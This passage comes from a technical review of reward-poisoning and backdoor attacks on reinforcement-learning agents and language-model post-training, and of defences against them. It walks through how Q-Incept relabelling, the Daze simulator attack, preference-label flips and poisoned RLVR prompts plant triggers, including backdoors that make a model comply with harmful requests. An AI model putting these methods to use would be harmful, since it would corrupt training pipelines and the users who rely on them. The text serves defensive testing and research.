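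A larger budget did not help the older attacks in the same way. At a poisoning rate of 2% on CAGE-2, *SleeperNets* reached 1.9% and *TrojDRL* 5.1%, while Q-Incept reached 98.6%. The limit still worked against an attacker confined to rewards in that task.

Training on Highway Merge lasts only 100,000 steps, which gives the attacker little time to learn which actions are good. When the researchers gave the attacker accurate value estimates from the start, its average success rate rose from 61.6% to 93.4%. The lower figure is therefore weak evidence that the task resists relabelling. An attacker could prepare such estimates in advance for any public simulator, so a trainer shouldn't treat 61.6% as the most that Q-Incept can achieve.

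The attack also works on DQN. In Q*bert it reached 92.6% at a poisoning rate of 0.5% and 88.5% at 1%. The benign returns were 14,092 and 13,574, compared with 13,724 for agents without poisoning. The attacker in this experiment altered records after the program had drawn them from the replay buffer. A range check at that point would not have detected the changes, because every reward was within the range.

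Q-Incept leaves one trace outside the data. It slows training, because the attacker has to train a second network. On the researchers' machine, training ran at 730 steps per second under Q-Incept, compared with 1,038 under *SleeperNets* and 987 under *TrojDRL*. The researchers expect that running the two networks in parallel would remove much of the delay, and an attacker with separate hardware might cause none.

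### Later work

*Toward Subspace-Perturbed Trajectory-Aware Backdoor Attacks in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, presented at ICML in 2026, describes an attack called SpecDRL that is designed to be less conspicuous. It hides the trigger in the parts of the observation the agent is least sensitive to, poisons the time steps that most influence learning, and keeps the change in returns within a bound. The paper reports attack success near 100% across 12 Atari games, with normal performance on the intended task.

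A bound on returns and a limit on the range of each reward catch different attacks. With a discount factor of 0.99, an attacker who raises one reward by 5 and lowers the next by 5/0.99, or about 5.05, leaves the return from every earlier step unchanged. If honest rewards lie between 0 and 1, a range check would catch both changes. Conversely, lowering 100 consecutive rewards from 1 to 0 stays within the range but reduces the return by about 63. SpecDRL's success rate is therefore not evidence that it would survive a range limit, though a trainer who watches only for unusual returns could well miss it.

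Yu and colleagues tested how well other defences work against the reward-limited attack of 2025. They measured how much of the performance lost to a backdoor each defence restores, where 0 means none and 1 means all. BIRD and SHINE, two defences that reconstruct the trigger and then retrain the agent, scored 0.88 and 1.07 against ordinary backdoors but only 0.64 and 0.72 against the reward-limited one. Yu and colleagues attribute the drop to the fact that both methods rely on reward anomalies, which this attack lacks. Their own method monitors the agent's choice of actions instead and scored 1.05 and 1.09.

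This evidence bears only indirectly on range limits, because all three defences work on an agent that someone else has already trained. The averages for ordinary backdoors also include tasks with several agents, so the two sets of scores may not cover the same tasks. Yu and colleagues left the study of attackers who adapt to their method for future work. Still, the drop suggests that an attacker who keeps rewards within the range can weaken other defences as well as the limit.

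### How to test a limit on a new task

A trainer can run the same kind of test on their own task, using an isolated copy of the training system. The choice of simulated attacker affects the result most. The attack should be designed for the limits L and U and use the whole range between them. If the trainer instead takes an attack designed for unlimited rewards and clips its rewards, as happened with *SleeperNets*, the test may show only that the limit breaks that attack's particular formula.

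The simulated attacker also needs the access a real one could plausibly get. If an outsider might be able to edit stored records, a test that falsifies only rewards is badly misleading. On CAGE-2 at the higher rate, such a test would have estimated the risk at 6% at most, even though relabelling succeeded 93% of the time.

An attack's success also depends on its trigger. Rathbun and colleagues left *BadRL* out of their 2025 comparison because they wanted to compare ways of poisoning, and an attacker can add a tuned trigger to any attack. That is reasonable for their purpose, but it means the low success rates in the first table come from plain triggers. *BadRL* needed only very small false rewards, so an attack with a tuned trigger might do considerably better under a limit than *TrojDRL* did.

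The test should cover several poisoning rates, including low ones. In Frogger, testing only at 0.3% would have made the limit appear to stop *SleeperNets* completely, but the attack succeeds 46% of the time at 0.1%. Rathbun and colleagues chose upper rates beyond which at least one attack would have noticeably reduced the benign return. This is a sensible maximum because a real attacker wants to avoid a visible loss in performance.

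The trainer should do several training runs at each rate, and five may be too few. If a backdoor takes hold in one run out of five on average, there is a 33% chance that it takes hold in none of five runs. With 14 runs, that chance falls below 5%. The trainer should also look at each run separately. Q-Incept's average of 60.1% in Pacman had a standard deviation of 46 points, close to the 49 that three complete successes and two complete failures would give.

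Each test needs both the attack success rate and the benign return, and neither means much without a comparison:

- An unpoisoned agent should see the trigger too. If it takes the target action 20% of the time anyway, a success rate of 20% is no sign of a backdoor.
- Unpoisoned agents trained with the same settings show what benign return to expect. An attack that succeeds but halves the return is less dangerous, because the trainer would probably notice.
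- The same attack should run without the limit. If it fails then as well, its failure under the limit proves nothing.

Finally, the test should use the same training program that the trainer will run. Many modern agents include techniques that keep a neural network able to learn late in training, but earlier backdoor studies mostly tested agents without them. *Angel or Demon*, another paper from ICML 2026, compares 14,664 cases to find out how these techniques affect the risk of a backdoor. A result from a standard PPO program may not carry over to an agent that uses them, so the trainer should repeat the test after any major change to the algorithm.

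## Check for attacks that do not falsify numerical rewards

A range check only tests the numbers that reach the agent. Q-Incept got past it mainly by relabelling stored actions, though it also falsified some rewards. Other attacks don't falsify rewards directly but corrupt something the rewards depend on, such as the simulated world, people's judgements or an answer key. Monitoring rewards more closely doesn't help against these attacks, so the trainer has to check those inputs.

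### Simulators that replace the agent's actions

Rathbun and colleagues designed Daze, their 2026 attack, for a dishonest simulator developer who can neither read nor change the rewards. It works like this:

1. On a small share of steps, the simulator adds the trigger to the observation.
2. If the agent responds with the target action, the simulator doesn't carry it out. It returns the same state without the trigger, and training continues as normal.
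3. If the agent responds with anything else, the simulator carries out random actions for several steps, whatever the agent chooses. A second mark in the observations, such as added noise, accompanies these steps.

Random actions usually turn out badly, so the agent's unfalsified rewards fall. It learns to take the target action whenever it sees the trigger, because that avoids the random actions. The target action does no harm in the simulator, but a deployed robot carries it out in the real world.

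Daze succeeds in the Prosper example, where a range limit stopped an attacker who could falsify only rewards. The target action is again to end the episode, with γ = 0.99. If the agent tries to end the episode in the triggered Start state, it moves to the normal Start state one step later and can then go to Prosper, so the action is worth 0.99 × 99, or about 98. If it tries to go to Prosper instead, the attack substitutes a random action, which ends the episode half the time and leads to Prosper the other half, for an average value of 49.5. The target action therefore looks about twice as good, although the agent has received only rewards of 0 and 1. The attack changes the continuation values, which the range limit doesn't restrict.

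The rewards are also correct. In the intersection task, the trainer's code subtracts 100 when the robot hits the other robot. If random actions cause a collision in the simulator, −100 is the correct reward. A monitor that recomputed every reward from the recorded states would find no errors.

### What Daze guarantees and how well it worked

The proof assumes that random behaviour is never optimal. More precisely, if a policy does no better than random choice in some state, there must be another policy that beats random choice in every state and has a higher return than the first policy from every state. Under this assumption, Rathbun and colleagues proved that the best policy in the manipulated simulator always takes the target action when the trigger appears, and that this policy is also best for the honest task.

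The assumption can fail, for example when two routes to a destination are equally long and either will do. Rathbun and colleagues argue that the attack should still work if the agent can later reach a state where random actions do harm. In the working version, the target action also delays the agent by one step. At γ = 0.99, this delay reduces the remaining return by about 1%, so the period of random actions has to reduce it by more than that.

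They trained PPO agents on four Atari games, three MuJoCo robotics tasks and simulated versions of two real robot tasks. The table shows averages over five training runs.

| Task | Steps with trigger | Steps in a random spell | Attack success rate | Benign return | Return without poisoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Q*bert | 0.3% | 0.12% | 99.3% | 18,052 | 17,322 |
| Frogger | 0.3% | 0.23% | 99.9% | 480 | 380 |
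| Pacman | 0.3% | 0.18% | 99.4% | 592 | 629 |
| Breakout | 0.3% | 0.19% | 97.6% | 466 | 477 |
| Half-Cheetah | 1% | 2.0% | 92.4% | 1,628 | 1,736 |
| Hopper | 1% | 0.3% | 94.1% | 2,322 | 2,085 |
| Reacher | 1% | 0.19% | 98.5% | −5.1 | −5.4 |
| Intersection | 1% | 2.3% | 92.3% | 227 | 238 |
| Waiter | 1% | 1.7% | 93.2% | 393 | 441 |

The largest loss of benign return was 11%, in Waiter, where a robot carries a ball on a plate to a table. That is within the variation between training runs, so a trainer would probably not notice it.

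The attack seems to work because of the random spells. In Hopper, their length depended on how far the agent's action was from the target. The success rate was between 25% and 40% with the shortest setting, and rose to between 86% and 94% when the spells were eight times as long. The attack also worked on other learning algorithms, though less reliably on DQN in Breakout, where the success rate was 74% with the trigger on 0.3% of steps and 90% with it on 1%.

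On the three MuJoCo tasks, Daze did much better than versions of *TrojDRL* and *SleeperNets* that could falsify rewards freely, neither of which passed 66% on any task. But Rathbun and colleagues had to adapt both attacks to continuous actions, and they suggest that a better adaptation may be needed, so the comparison doesn't show that attacks on rewards are weak in such tasks.

The success rates for Intersection and Waiter come from simulation. For the physical robots, the evidence is videos and recorded speeds from a few runs. The trigger was a plus-shaped piece of foam hanging from the ceiling. In one run at the intersection, the robot began to stop, then drove on into the other robot once the trigger came into view. The waiter robot turned sharply left, hit a wall and dropped the ball. These runs show that the backdoor can still work on real hardware, but not how reliably it does so.

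### Compare commands with what happened

Comparing the agent's chosen action with the resulting change in the simulated world would reveal Daze. If the agent commands both wheels to go forward at the same speed and the robot turns on the spot, the simulator has carried out a different action. The target action is also detectable, because the world stands still for one step. To make the comparison, a trainer can run recorded actions through a second simulator or check the results against simple physics.

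The comparison has to cover many steps. If the trigger appears on 0.3% of them, a random sample of 1,000 steps has a 95% chance of including at least one step with the trigger. A dishonest developer could also delay the attack until later in training, so the sample should come from the real training run.

A mismatch is not always a sign of an attack. Robotics teams often use domain randomisation, which means deliberately disturbing observations and actions so that the agent can cope with the real world. Rathbun and colleagues point out that a developer could hide Daze among these disturbances. The suspicious pattern is a disturbance that tends to follow a particular mark in the observations unless the agent takes a specific action. The researchers know of no defence that applies directly to Daze, and expect that detecting this pattern without many false alarms will need new methods. For now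 they recommend simulators whose code the trainer can inspect, but acknowledge that inspection can miss things.

### Flipped preference labels

When a language model's rewards come from a network that predicts people's preferences, that network, the reward model, learns from comparisons. People see two answers to the same prompt and mark the better one. The usual assumption, known as the Bradley–Terry model, is that

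P(A preferred to B) = e^r(A) / (e^r(A) + e^r(B))

where r(A) and r(B) are the scores of the two answers. An attacker can flip labels, marking the worse answer as the better one. *Sequential Data Poisoning in LLM Post-Training* (2026) gives an example of a backdoor made this way, in which poisoned comparisons teach the reward model to prefer compliance with harmful requests when a trigger is present.

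Suppose 100 people compare A and B, and 80 prefer A. The reward model learns to score A higher by ln(80/20), or about 1.39. If an attacker flips 40 of the labels that favour A, 40 labels now favour A and 60 favour B, so the model learns to score B higher by ln(60/40), or about 0.41. Any range wide enough for the honest scores also allows the poisoned ones. Clipping the learned reward can't restore A's lead, because clipping either keeps two scores in the same order or makes them equal.

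Direct preference optimisation (DPO) adjusts the language model to raise the probability of preferred answers relative to rejected ones. It does not use a reward model, so there is no reward for a trainer to clip.

The effect of flipping a label is easiest to calculate for a log-linear policy, a simple model that scores each answer by a weighted sum of fixed features. The flip shifts the gradient, the direction in which training adjusts the weights, by an amount that depends only on the two answers being compared. *Efficient Preference Poisoning Attack on Offline RLHF* (2026) describes an attack in which the attacker calculates the shift from each possible flip and the total shift that would lead training to the target policy, then searches for a set of flips that adds up to that total, exactly or approximately. If the features are bounded, so is the effect of each flip. The damage then depends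 on which labels the attacker can change and how many, as it does with rewards under a range limit.

Yang, Xu and Lai (2026), in *Robust Direct Preference Optimization under Preference Label-Flip Attacks*, measured this damage on 160,000 comparisons. They flipped 48,000 of the labels (30%), which they describe as a severe stress test, not an estimate of what happens in practice. They then calculated the KL divergence between the resulting policy and one trained on clean labels, which is 0 if the two are identical. When the attacker flipped the pairs with the greatest effect on the gradient, the divergence for plain DPO was 0.155.

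Their defence removes the highest-impact pairs before training, without trying to work out which labels are false. It reduced the divergence to 0.018. Giving those pairs less weight instead of removing them reduced it to 0.064. The benefit was much smaller against an attack that chose its flips to reach a particular target policy. When the researchers added a penalty for moving far from the starting model, removing pairs lowered the divergence only from 0.130 to 0.118.

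The defence requires an upper bound on the number of flips. The guarantee fails if the bound is too low, and the trainer throws away good data if it is too high. In the main experiment, the trainer discarded 30% of the comparisons. The theory covers only log-linear policies, and the experiments mostly used small models of that kind, so the results are weak evidence of how much harm the same flips would do to a large language model.

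A trainer can check for flipped labels by having trusted people relabel some of the pairs. Honest people often disagree, so a single mismatch is weak evidence of an attack. If two honest annotators disagree on 25% of pairs, flipping 30% of the labels raises disagreement to 40%, which a sample of 100 pairs would probably reveal. Flipping 2% raises it only to 26%. That difference would reach two standard errors only with about 7,500 pairs, even if the trainer knew the honest rate exactly.

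A trainer could use Yang and colleagues' impact score to choose which pairs to relabel first. The score doesn't depend on which answer is labelled as better, so an attacker can't lower it by flipping a pair's label. However, the flips in the targeted attack were not concentrated on the highest-impact pairs, so the relabelled sample should also include some random pairs.

### Poisoned prompts in pass/fail training

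Training in which a program marks a language model's answers right or wrong is a good test of what a range limit can do alone, because every reward is 0 or 1. Many developers use GRPO (group relative policy optimisation), which rescales rewards within a group of answers to the same prompt, as described earlier.

*Sequential Data Poisoning in LLM Post-Training* describes GRPO as essentially robust to preference poisoning because it uses no preference labels. This is right about preference poisoning, but the training still depends on prompts, answer keys and a checking program, and an attacker may be able to alter any of them.

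In *Backdoors in RLVR*, Guo, Shi and colleagues (2026) planted a backdoor without changing the checker, by adding about 200 poisoned prompts to the training data, around 2% of the total. Each prompt combines an ordinary problem with a harmful request so that the model tends to earn the point only if it complies with both, and a refusal earns 0.

Rescaling amplifies a reward of 1 that is rare within its group, so training strongly reinforces compliance even if the model seldom complies at first.

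A small model trained on mathematics gave harmful answers 74% of the time when the trigger was present, compared with 12% before training and 14% after training on clean data. Across five models and three kinds of task, the rate ranged from 61% to 76%. The bound on rewards did not prevent this, because every reward was a correct 0 or 1.

A trainer would have seen few other signs of the attack. The small model scored 63.5 on its mathematics tests, compared with 62.1 after clean training, and its safety score without the trigger was 32.1, compared with 32.5. The curves for reward and for entropy, a measure of how varied the model's outputs are, looked normal. Guo and colleagues also found that about 200 poisoned prompts were enough whatever the size of the dataset, so a low percentage of poisoned data does not rule out a successful attack. Four existing defences reduced the attack's success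 by only about 10% on average.

Checking the full text of the answers that pass would detect the attack. The checking program tests only the solution to the problem, and the harmful text is elsewhere in the answer. Guo and colleagues used a judge model to find prompts that produced harmful answers, and a trainer could run a similar judge during training. Screening the prompts before training also helps, because the attack needs long instructions as its trigger, which Guo and colleagues acknowledge makes it easier to detect.

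### Poisoned answers from other machines

Some teams spread GRPO over many computers, which share their generated answers and may belong to different people. *Hail to the Thief* (Blagoev, Ersoy and Chen, 2025) showed that a dishonest participant can poison the others' models with answers that deserve a reward of 1. GRPO uses a single number for the whole answer, so when the final result is right, the model also learns everything that came before it.

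In most of their experiments one participant in four was malicious, and all the models were small. They tried four attacks:

- A harmless phrase inserted into the reasoning appeared in almost all of the honest models' answers within about 40 rounds of training.
- The false equation 2 + 2 = 5 reached a success rate of around 90%.
- Code that imports a library the attacker could control appeared in more than half of the programs.
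- Needlessly long answers more than doubled the length of the honest models' output, which makes the models more expensive to run.

The attacker doesn't need the answer key. It can generate several solutions and use the most common result, which is often right.

Blagoev and colleagues considered filtering out answers with unusual rewards but rejected the idea because a rare high reward early in training is often a real success that the model needs in order to improve. They tested two checks on the answers' text instead. The first is whether each token (a word or piece of a word) is among the 50 most likely at that point under the shared model. This check stopped the inserted phrase and the imported library, but not the false equation, because "5" is a plausible enough continuation. It also works only if all participants have the same model.

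The second check gives each answer to a separate judge model and sets the reward to 0 if the judge finds anything malicious. This also stopped the phrase and the library, but the false equation spread for about 50 rounds before the honest models unlearned it. The judge accepted only about 75% of honest answers. It let through 4% of the answers with the inserted phrase when it reasoned before deciding, and 86% when it did not. A larger judge let through 37%.

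Neither check stopped the overlong answers, which were correct and came from the shared model. A limit on length would contain them. Blagoev and colleagues also suggest making generation exactly reproducible, so that participants with identical models can regenerate each other's answers and reject any that differ, but they didn't implement this. Their attackers did not try to evade the checks, so the results may overstate the protection the checks provide.

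### Wrong answer keys and faulty checkers

If the answer key is wrong, the program gives a wrong answer a valid reward of 1. The best measurements of the harm come from studies of errors, not of deliberate attacks. In *Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, Zhu and Kang (2026) trained a model on mathematics problems with different shares of wrong keys. Accuracy fell by 1.5% when 10% of the keys were wrong, and by 8% to 10% when all of them were. When the keys were random numbers, the model ended up worse than it had been before training.

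The wrong keys matched mistakes the model already tended to make, so its average training reward was 149% higher than on clean data. A trainer watching only the reward would have wrongly concluded that training was going unusually well.

Earlier studies found that models learn almost as well from entirely wrong answer keys. Zhu and Kang re-examined one such dataset and found that at least 16% of the keys labelled wrong were right. *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* (2026) reports a more optimistic result for Qwen models, which kept their gains in mathematics and science with up to 70% of the keys wrong. In the same paper, a Llama model learned the wrong mathematics answers almost as fast as the right ones. The two papers' results may be compatible, since a model can improve on its starting point and still do worse than one trained on correct keys.

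Some wrong answer keys do more harm than others. *Can LLMs Learn to Reason Robustly under Noisy Supervision?* (2026) distinguishes keys with wrong answers the model might produce from keys with answers it can't. In GRPO, if no answer in the group matches the key, every answer gets a reward of 0 and the model learns nothing from that prompt. But if the key matches a common mistake, training rewards that mistake. An attacker would choose keys that match common mistakes, so tolerance of random errors is weak evidence of resistance to an attack.

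Errors in the checking program can also harm training. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable yet Noisy Rewards under Imperfect Verifiers* (2025) finds that wrongly failing an answer slows learning, while wrongly passing one rewards patterns that the model can exploit. *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough* (2026) reaches a less worrying conclusion, as its title suggests. Both papers study accidental errors, and there is no comparably solid evidence on deliberately sabotaged checkers. None of these studies repeated the same training with unbounded rewards, so they can't show how much the bound reduced the damage.

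To find wrong answer keys, the trainer has to solve some of the problems independently. Zhu and Kang had a strong language model list every valid answer, used a program to compare answers, had a second model judge the remaining cases, and reviewed 100 examples manually. For a separate set of 600 database queries written by people, they corrected the keys by hand, had a second person verify each correction, and found that 62% of the keys were wrong. Training on the original keys gave 5% to 12% lower accuracy than training on the corrected ones.

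The trainer can regularly test the checker on a private set of answers known to be right or wrong. The set should include wrong answers that look right, and answers that contain the correct result alongside text the model should never produce.

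## Add protections for what the limit leaves open

A range limit doesn't catch false rewards that are the same size as true ones. The most direct remedy is to give the learner some rewards that the attacker can't change. Where that is impractical, a trainer can use a learner whose performance drops only slightly when a small share of its data is false, or can plan as if someone has already changed the rewards. Trainers need other checks against attackers who edit records or build simulators.

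### Verify some of the rewards

Rangi and colleagues let a bandit learner decide in each round whether to accept the reward it receives or use extra resources to read the true one. The attacker can change every unverified reward to any value from 0 to 1 but can't affect a verified one.

Their simplest scheme, Secure-ETC (for "explore, then commit"), verifies every reward until the learner is confident which action is best. The learner then repeats that action for the remaining rounds and ignores all further rewards, so falsifying them can no longer change its choices.

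The bandit agent with mean rewards of 0.8 and 0.5 can need few verified rewards. If the trainer knows that the gap Δ between the two means is at least 0.3, then (log T)/Δ² verified rewards per action are enough to pick the better action with a probability of at least 1 − 1/T. That is 154 per action for a million rounds and 230 for a billion. A gap of 0.03 would require 100 times as many.

Rangi and colleagues showed that the number of verifications still grows only with log T when the learner doesn't know the gap. They also proved that, under any scheme where the number grows more slowly than log T, an attacker can make the regret grow faster than it normally would.

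Secure-ETC has a small chance of never finishing its exploration. Secure-UCB avoids a separate exploration phase by building verification into UCB. Here N counts only the verified rewards for an action:

1. The learner tries each action once and verifies the reward.
2. It makes a cautious estimate of the gap between the best action and the runner-up. It lowers the leader's mean by √(3 log T / N), raises the runner-up's mean by the same expression with its own N, and subtracts. If the result is negative, it uses 0.
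3. It chooses the action with the highest value of mean + √(400 log T / N).
4. If N for that action is at most 1200 log T / gap², it verifies the reward and updates the mean and N. Otherwise it ignores the reward.
5. It repeats the process from step 2.

While the estimated gap is 0, the threshold in step 4 is infinite and the learner verifies every reward. The threshold falls as evidence accumulates, and eventually the leading action passes it. From then on, the learner almost certainly keeps choosing the best action. The paper's description suggests that the learner might use some unverified rewards, but its pseudo-code discards them all.

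Secure-UCB's large constants can make it verify a large share of the rewards in a short training run. With two actions and a million rounds, it would verify roughly 300,000 rewards if the gap is 0.3, and all million if the gap is 0.1. Over a billion rounds with a gap of 0.3, it would verify about 440,000, or less than 0.05%. For a short run, a trainer who can put a lower bound on the gap should use the simpler calculation.

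### When the budget is fixed

The log T result allows verification to continue until the learner has enough evidence. A trainer who fixes a budget of B verifications in advance may run out before then. B verified rewards spread over K actions can't reliably reveal a difference in average reward smaller than about √(K/B), and an attacker who falsifies all the unverified rewards can hide such a difference for the whole run. Rangi and colleagues proved that the worst-case regret is then at least proportional to T√(K/B). Unless the budget grows as fast as T, the learner can't fully recover from an attacker with unlimited contamination.

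The remaining loss may still be acceptable. With two actions and 10,000 verifications, the hidden gap is about 0.014. Over a million rounds, this adds up to a loss on the order of 14,000, compared with a total reward of up to a million.

Verified rewards can also tighten a range limit. Another algorithm, Secure-BARBAR, first spends its budget on a verified mean for each action. It then learns from unverified rewards too, but clips their average to a narrow band around the verified mean. The band extends on each side by

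√(ln(2/p) / 2n) + Δ/16

where n is the number of verified rewards for the action, p is the accepted probability of error and Δ is the current estimate of how far the action falls short of the best one. With n = 1,000 and p = 5%, the first term is 0.043. An attacker who falsified every later reward for the action with a mean of 0.8 could drag an unclipped average down to 0. Secure-BARBAR would keep it within about 0.05 of 0.8 once Δ is small.

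The proof for Secure-BARBAR covers only an attacker who must choose the false rewards before seeing which action the learner picks. Someone who intercepts the link between the environment and the learner can see the action before choosing. Rangi and colleagues outline a version for that case, but it requires the trainer to know the attacker's total contamination in advance.

### Verification in longer tasks

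Rangi and colleagues leave the extension to reinforcement learning for future work, but part of the idea carries over easily. If the attacker falsifies only rewards, the agent can use every step to learn how its actions change the state, but only verified steps to learn the rewards for those actions.

The number of verifications is harder to carry over. The agent needs verified rewards for every state and action that matters. If every estimated reward is off by e, a return can be off by e/(1 − γ). At γ = 0.99, the reward estimates therefore have to be 100 times as accurate as the returns, which can take 10,000 times as many samples when rewards are noisy. If the reward for a given state and action never varies, one verified sample of each pair is enough.

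In many simulated tasks, the trainer's own code computes the reward from the state and action. A separate machine can then recompute every reward with little computation, so the trainer doesn't need to choose which ones to verify. This works only if the states and actions are genuine. Verification requires substantial resources mainly where the reward comes from people or from events in the real world.

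A trainer who lacks the resources to replace the false rewards can still audit a random sample to find out whether there are any. Finding at least one with 95% probability takes about 3/β audits, where β is the poisoning rate. That is 10,000 audits at 0.03%, a rate at which relabelling still worked in Q*bert, and 150,000 at the 0.002% of *BadRL*. The attacker must not be able to predict which steps the trainer will audit.

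### Learners that tolerate some false rewards

An attacker who can falsify only a small share of rewards may still do unlimited damage if there is no range limit. Maity and Mitra (2024), in *Robust Q-Learning under Corrupted Rewards*, proved this for ordinary Q-learning. In their model, each reward is false with probability ε, and the agent learns the values of a task whose mean rewards are

(1 − ε) × true mean + ε × false mean

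Their example includes a choice between two actions that earn 1 and −1 and lead to equally good futures. In 1% of cases (ε = 1%), the attacker replaces the 1 with −C and the −1 with C. The agent prefers the wrong action if C is above 99. With rewards limited to between −1 and 1, C can't exceed 1, so the learned mean rewards are at worst 0.98 and −0.98, and the agent still chooses correctly.

The same reasoning gives a general bound for Q-learning with a range limit. False rewards can shift each mean reward by at most ε(U − L), so they can change the return of any policy by at most ε(U − L)/(1 − γ). The policy the agent learns can fall short of the best one by at most twice that amount. With ε = 1%, γ = 0.99 and a range of 0 to 1, the shortfall is at most 2, while returns can be as high as 100.

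Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2021) proved in *Robust Policy Gradient against Strong Data Corruption* that for any algorithm there is a task on which it has at least a one-in-four chance of falling short by ε/(2(1 − γ)), which is 0.5 in the same example. Their attacker controls a share ε of whole episodes and can falsify the next state as well as the reward, so the two figures are only roughly comparable. Still, the comparison suggests that a more sophisticated learner could do little better than a range limit against false rewards scattered at random.

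Zhang and colleagues also studied natural policy gradient, which estimates action values by linear regression and shifts the policy towards actions with higher values. If the false rewards lie between 0 and 1, the ordinary version of this method loses return roughly in proportion to √ε, because false data add to the squared error of the regression in proportion to ε and the loss of return grows with the square root of that error. The method can be used without knowing ε.

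If false rewards can be any size, a single episode can ruin the regression. Filtered Policy Gradient therefore uses a regression method called SEVER, which measures how strongly each data point pulls on the fitted weights. SEVER finds the direction in which these pulls vary most and, if they vary too much, removes the points with the most extreme pulls. It then refits the regression and repeats the test until no more points need removing. With this filter, the loss grows with the fourth root of ε, which is a weaker guarantee than the one for limited rewards without a filter.

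Neither guarantee puts a useful limit on the actual loss at common discount factors. For a task whose states and actions can be listed in a table, with γ = 0.99, the bound for the ordinary method exceeds the largest possible return unless the attacker controls fewer than about one episode in a million. This is true even if the bound's unknown constants are as small as 1.

The experiments are more informative. Zhang and colleagues trained agents on six MuJoCo tasks while an attacker corrupted 1% of episodes. In those episodes, the attacker reversed the sign of each reward and multiplied it by up to 64, choosing the factor that did the most damage to each learner. The ordinary agent failed on all six tasks, while the filtered agent did about as well as it did without an attack. Each result comes from three training runs.

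On Humanoid, the hardest task, the ordinary agent also learned well when the factor was 1, 2 or 4. The attack evidently depended on very large rewards, which a range limit would have removed. The filter caught more of the false data as the factor grew, so it is least effective against small false rewards. A range limit is also likely to miss these.

### Clip to a known range or trim the extremes

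Maity and Mitra proposed in 2024 to estimate the mean reward of each state and action with a trimmed mean when honest rewards have no known range. The method splits the observed rewards in half. It takes a low and a high percentile from the first half, clips the second half to those values and averages the result. It then limits the average as well, in case the estimate fails.

Even with ε = 1%, the method clips at about the 8th and 92nd percentiles or closer to the median. Like the percentile limits above, it can erase a rare reward, even though the resulting error in the mean is small by the theorem's standards.

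*Corruption-Tolerant Asynchronous Q-learning with Near-Optimal Rates* (Maity and Mitra, 2025) extends the method to an agent that sees one state and action at a time. It also proves that an error proportional to √ε is unavoidable if the trainer knows only that the honest rewards have a finite variance. In that case, the learner can't tell whether a rare large reward is honest or false.

A known range removes much of this uncertainty. Maity and Mitra (2026) showed in *Robust Asynchronous Q-Learning under Reward and State Corruption via Batching* that clipping to known bounds reduces the part of the error due to false rewards from order √ε to order ε. The table omits constant factors. Its first two rows concern lost return, and its last two concern the error in a mean reward.

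| Method | False rewards | Grows with | At ε = 1% | At ε = 0.01% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natural policy gradient | Between 0 and 1 | √ε | 0.1 | 0.01 |
| Filtered Policy Gradient | Any size | Fourth root of ε | 0.32 | 0.1 |
| Trimmed mean | Any size | √ε | 0.1 | 0.01 |
| Mean after clipping to a known range | Any size before clipping | ε | 0.01 | 0.0001 |

A trainer who knows the natural range of the rewards should therefore clip rewards to that range or reject those outside it, and use trimming only when the bounds are unknown. Trimming also requires an estimate of ε, which a trainer rarely has.

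The 2026 algorithm also tolerates some false next states, which a limit on rewards can't restrict. It collects a batch of rewards and next-state values for each state and action, computes a robust average of each, and updates its estimates once per batch. Its error is the normal statistical error plus a term that grows with the share of corrupted data. The proof covers only tasks with few enough states and actions to list in a table.

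None of these guarantees rules out a backdoor. Zhang and colleagues bound the loss of return on the honest task, but a successful backdoor barely changes that return. Maity and Mitra bound the error for every state and action, but they assume that the attacker can't concentrate false rewards on a few of them. A backdoor attacker concentrates false rewards on the triggered states, where averaging can't recover the true reward because all the data are false.

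### Plan for the worst rewards that fit the data

A trainer who sees only the poisoned rewards may still be able to work out what the attacker could have changed. In *Defense Against Reward Poisoning Attacks in Reinforcement Learning*, Banihashem, Singla and Radanovic (2021) assume the attacker makes the smallest change to the rewards that puts the target policy ahead of every other policy by a chosen margin. They measure the change as the square root of the summed squared differences between the original and poisoned rewards.

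Such an attacker makes an alternative look worse only until it trails the target policy by exactly the margin. Alternatives that trail by exactly that amount are therefore suspect. The attacker had no need to make those that trail by more look worse.

In a bandit where action A earns 1 and action B earns 0, the smallest change that puts B ahead by 0.1 is to lower A to 0.45 and raise B to 0.55. A range limit of 0 to 1 doesn't catch this because both altered rewards are within the range. An agent with no other defence always chooses B and earns a true reward of 0.

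An agent with the defence sees that A trails B by exactly 0.1. The true rewards could be 0.45 + x for A and 0.55 − x for B, where x is at least 0. The agent's expected true reward falls as x rises unless it chooses A at least half the time. Within that limit, choosing each action half the time earns the most on the poisoned rewards, so the agent does that and earns 0.5 on the true rewards.

In longer tasks, the defence uses a policy's occupancy, the discounted share of time the policy spends on each state and action. For each suspect alternative, it takes the occupancy of a policy that departs from the target there and subtracts the target policy's occupancy. The true rewards must equal the poisoned rewards plus non-negative multiples of these differences. The agent considers only policies whose occupancy has a non-negative dot product with every difference, because the unknown corrections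 then cannot lower their return. Among these, it chooses the policy that earns the most on the poisoned rewards. Standard software can solve this linear program efficiently.

Banihashem and colleagues proved that the resulting policy earns at least as much on the true rewards as on the poisoned ones. The trainer therefore has a guaranteed minimum without knowing the true rewards. In a chain of four states, the best policy scores 0.34 on the true rewards, the attacker's policy −0.42 and the defended policy 0.03. (The figure's caption appears to swap the attacker's scores on the true and poisoned rewards.)

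The guarantee depends heavily on the attacker making the smallest change needed to mislead the agent, but an attacker who can edit the whole log has little reason to do so. Suppose the attacker in the bandit example swaps the rewards, so that A earns 0 and B earns 1. B now leads by 1, not 0.1, so a defence designed for a margin of 0.1 doesn't detect the change and always chooses B. If the trainer allows for margins of up to 1, the defence catches the swap, but it also makes the agent choose at random when B really earns 1 and A earns 0.

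The trainer must also know how actions change the state, and every policy must keep visiting every state, which excludes tasks with dead ends. Even when all the assumptions hold, the defended policy can do worse on the true rewards than the attacker's policy. Banihashem and colleagues give a condition that the trainer can check. When it holds, the defence limits the damage relative to the attacker's policy. The method best suits small tasks with logged rewards and an attacker who must keep changes small to avoid notice.

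### Look at the rewards inside the range

A trainer can also check whether rewards within the limit follow their usual pattern. Tashman and Cherkaoui (2026), in *Trustworthy AI-Driven Dynamic Hybrid RIS*, combine reward clipping with a filter based on the mean and variance. Their agent controls a surface that reflects radio signals towards receivers. They wanted a defence fast enough to run in real time, and report that it maintained the network's performance under attack.

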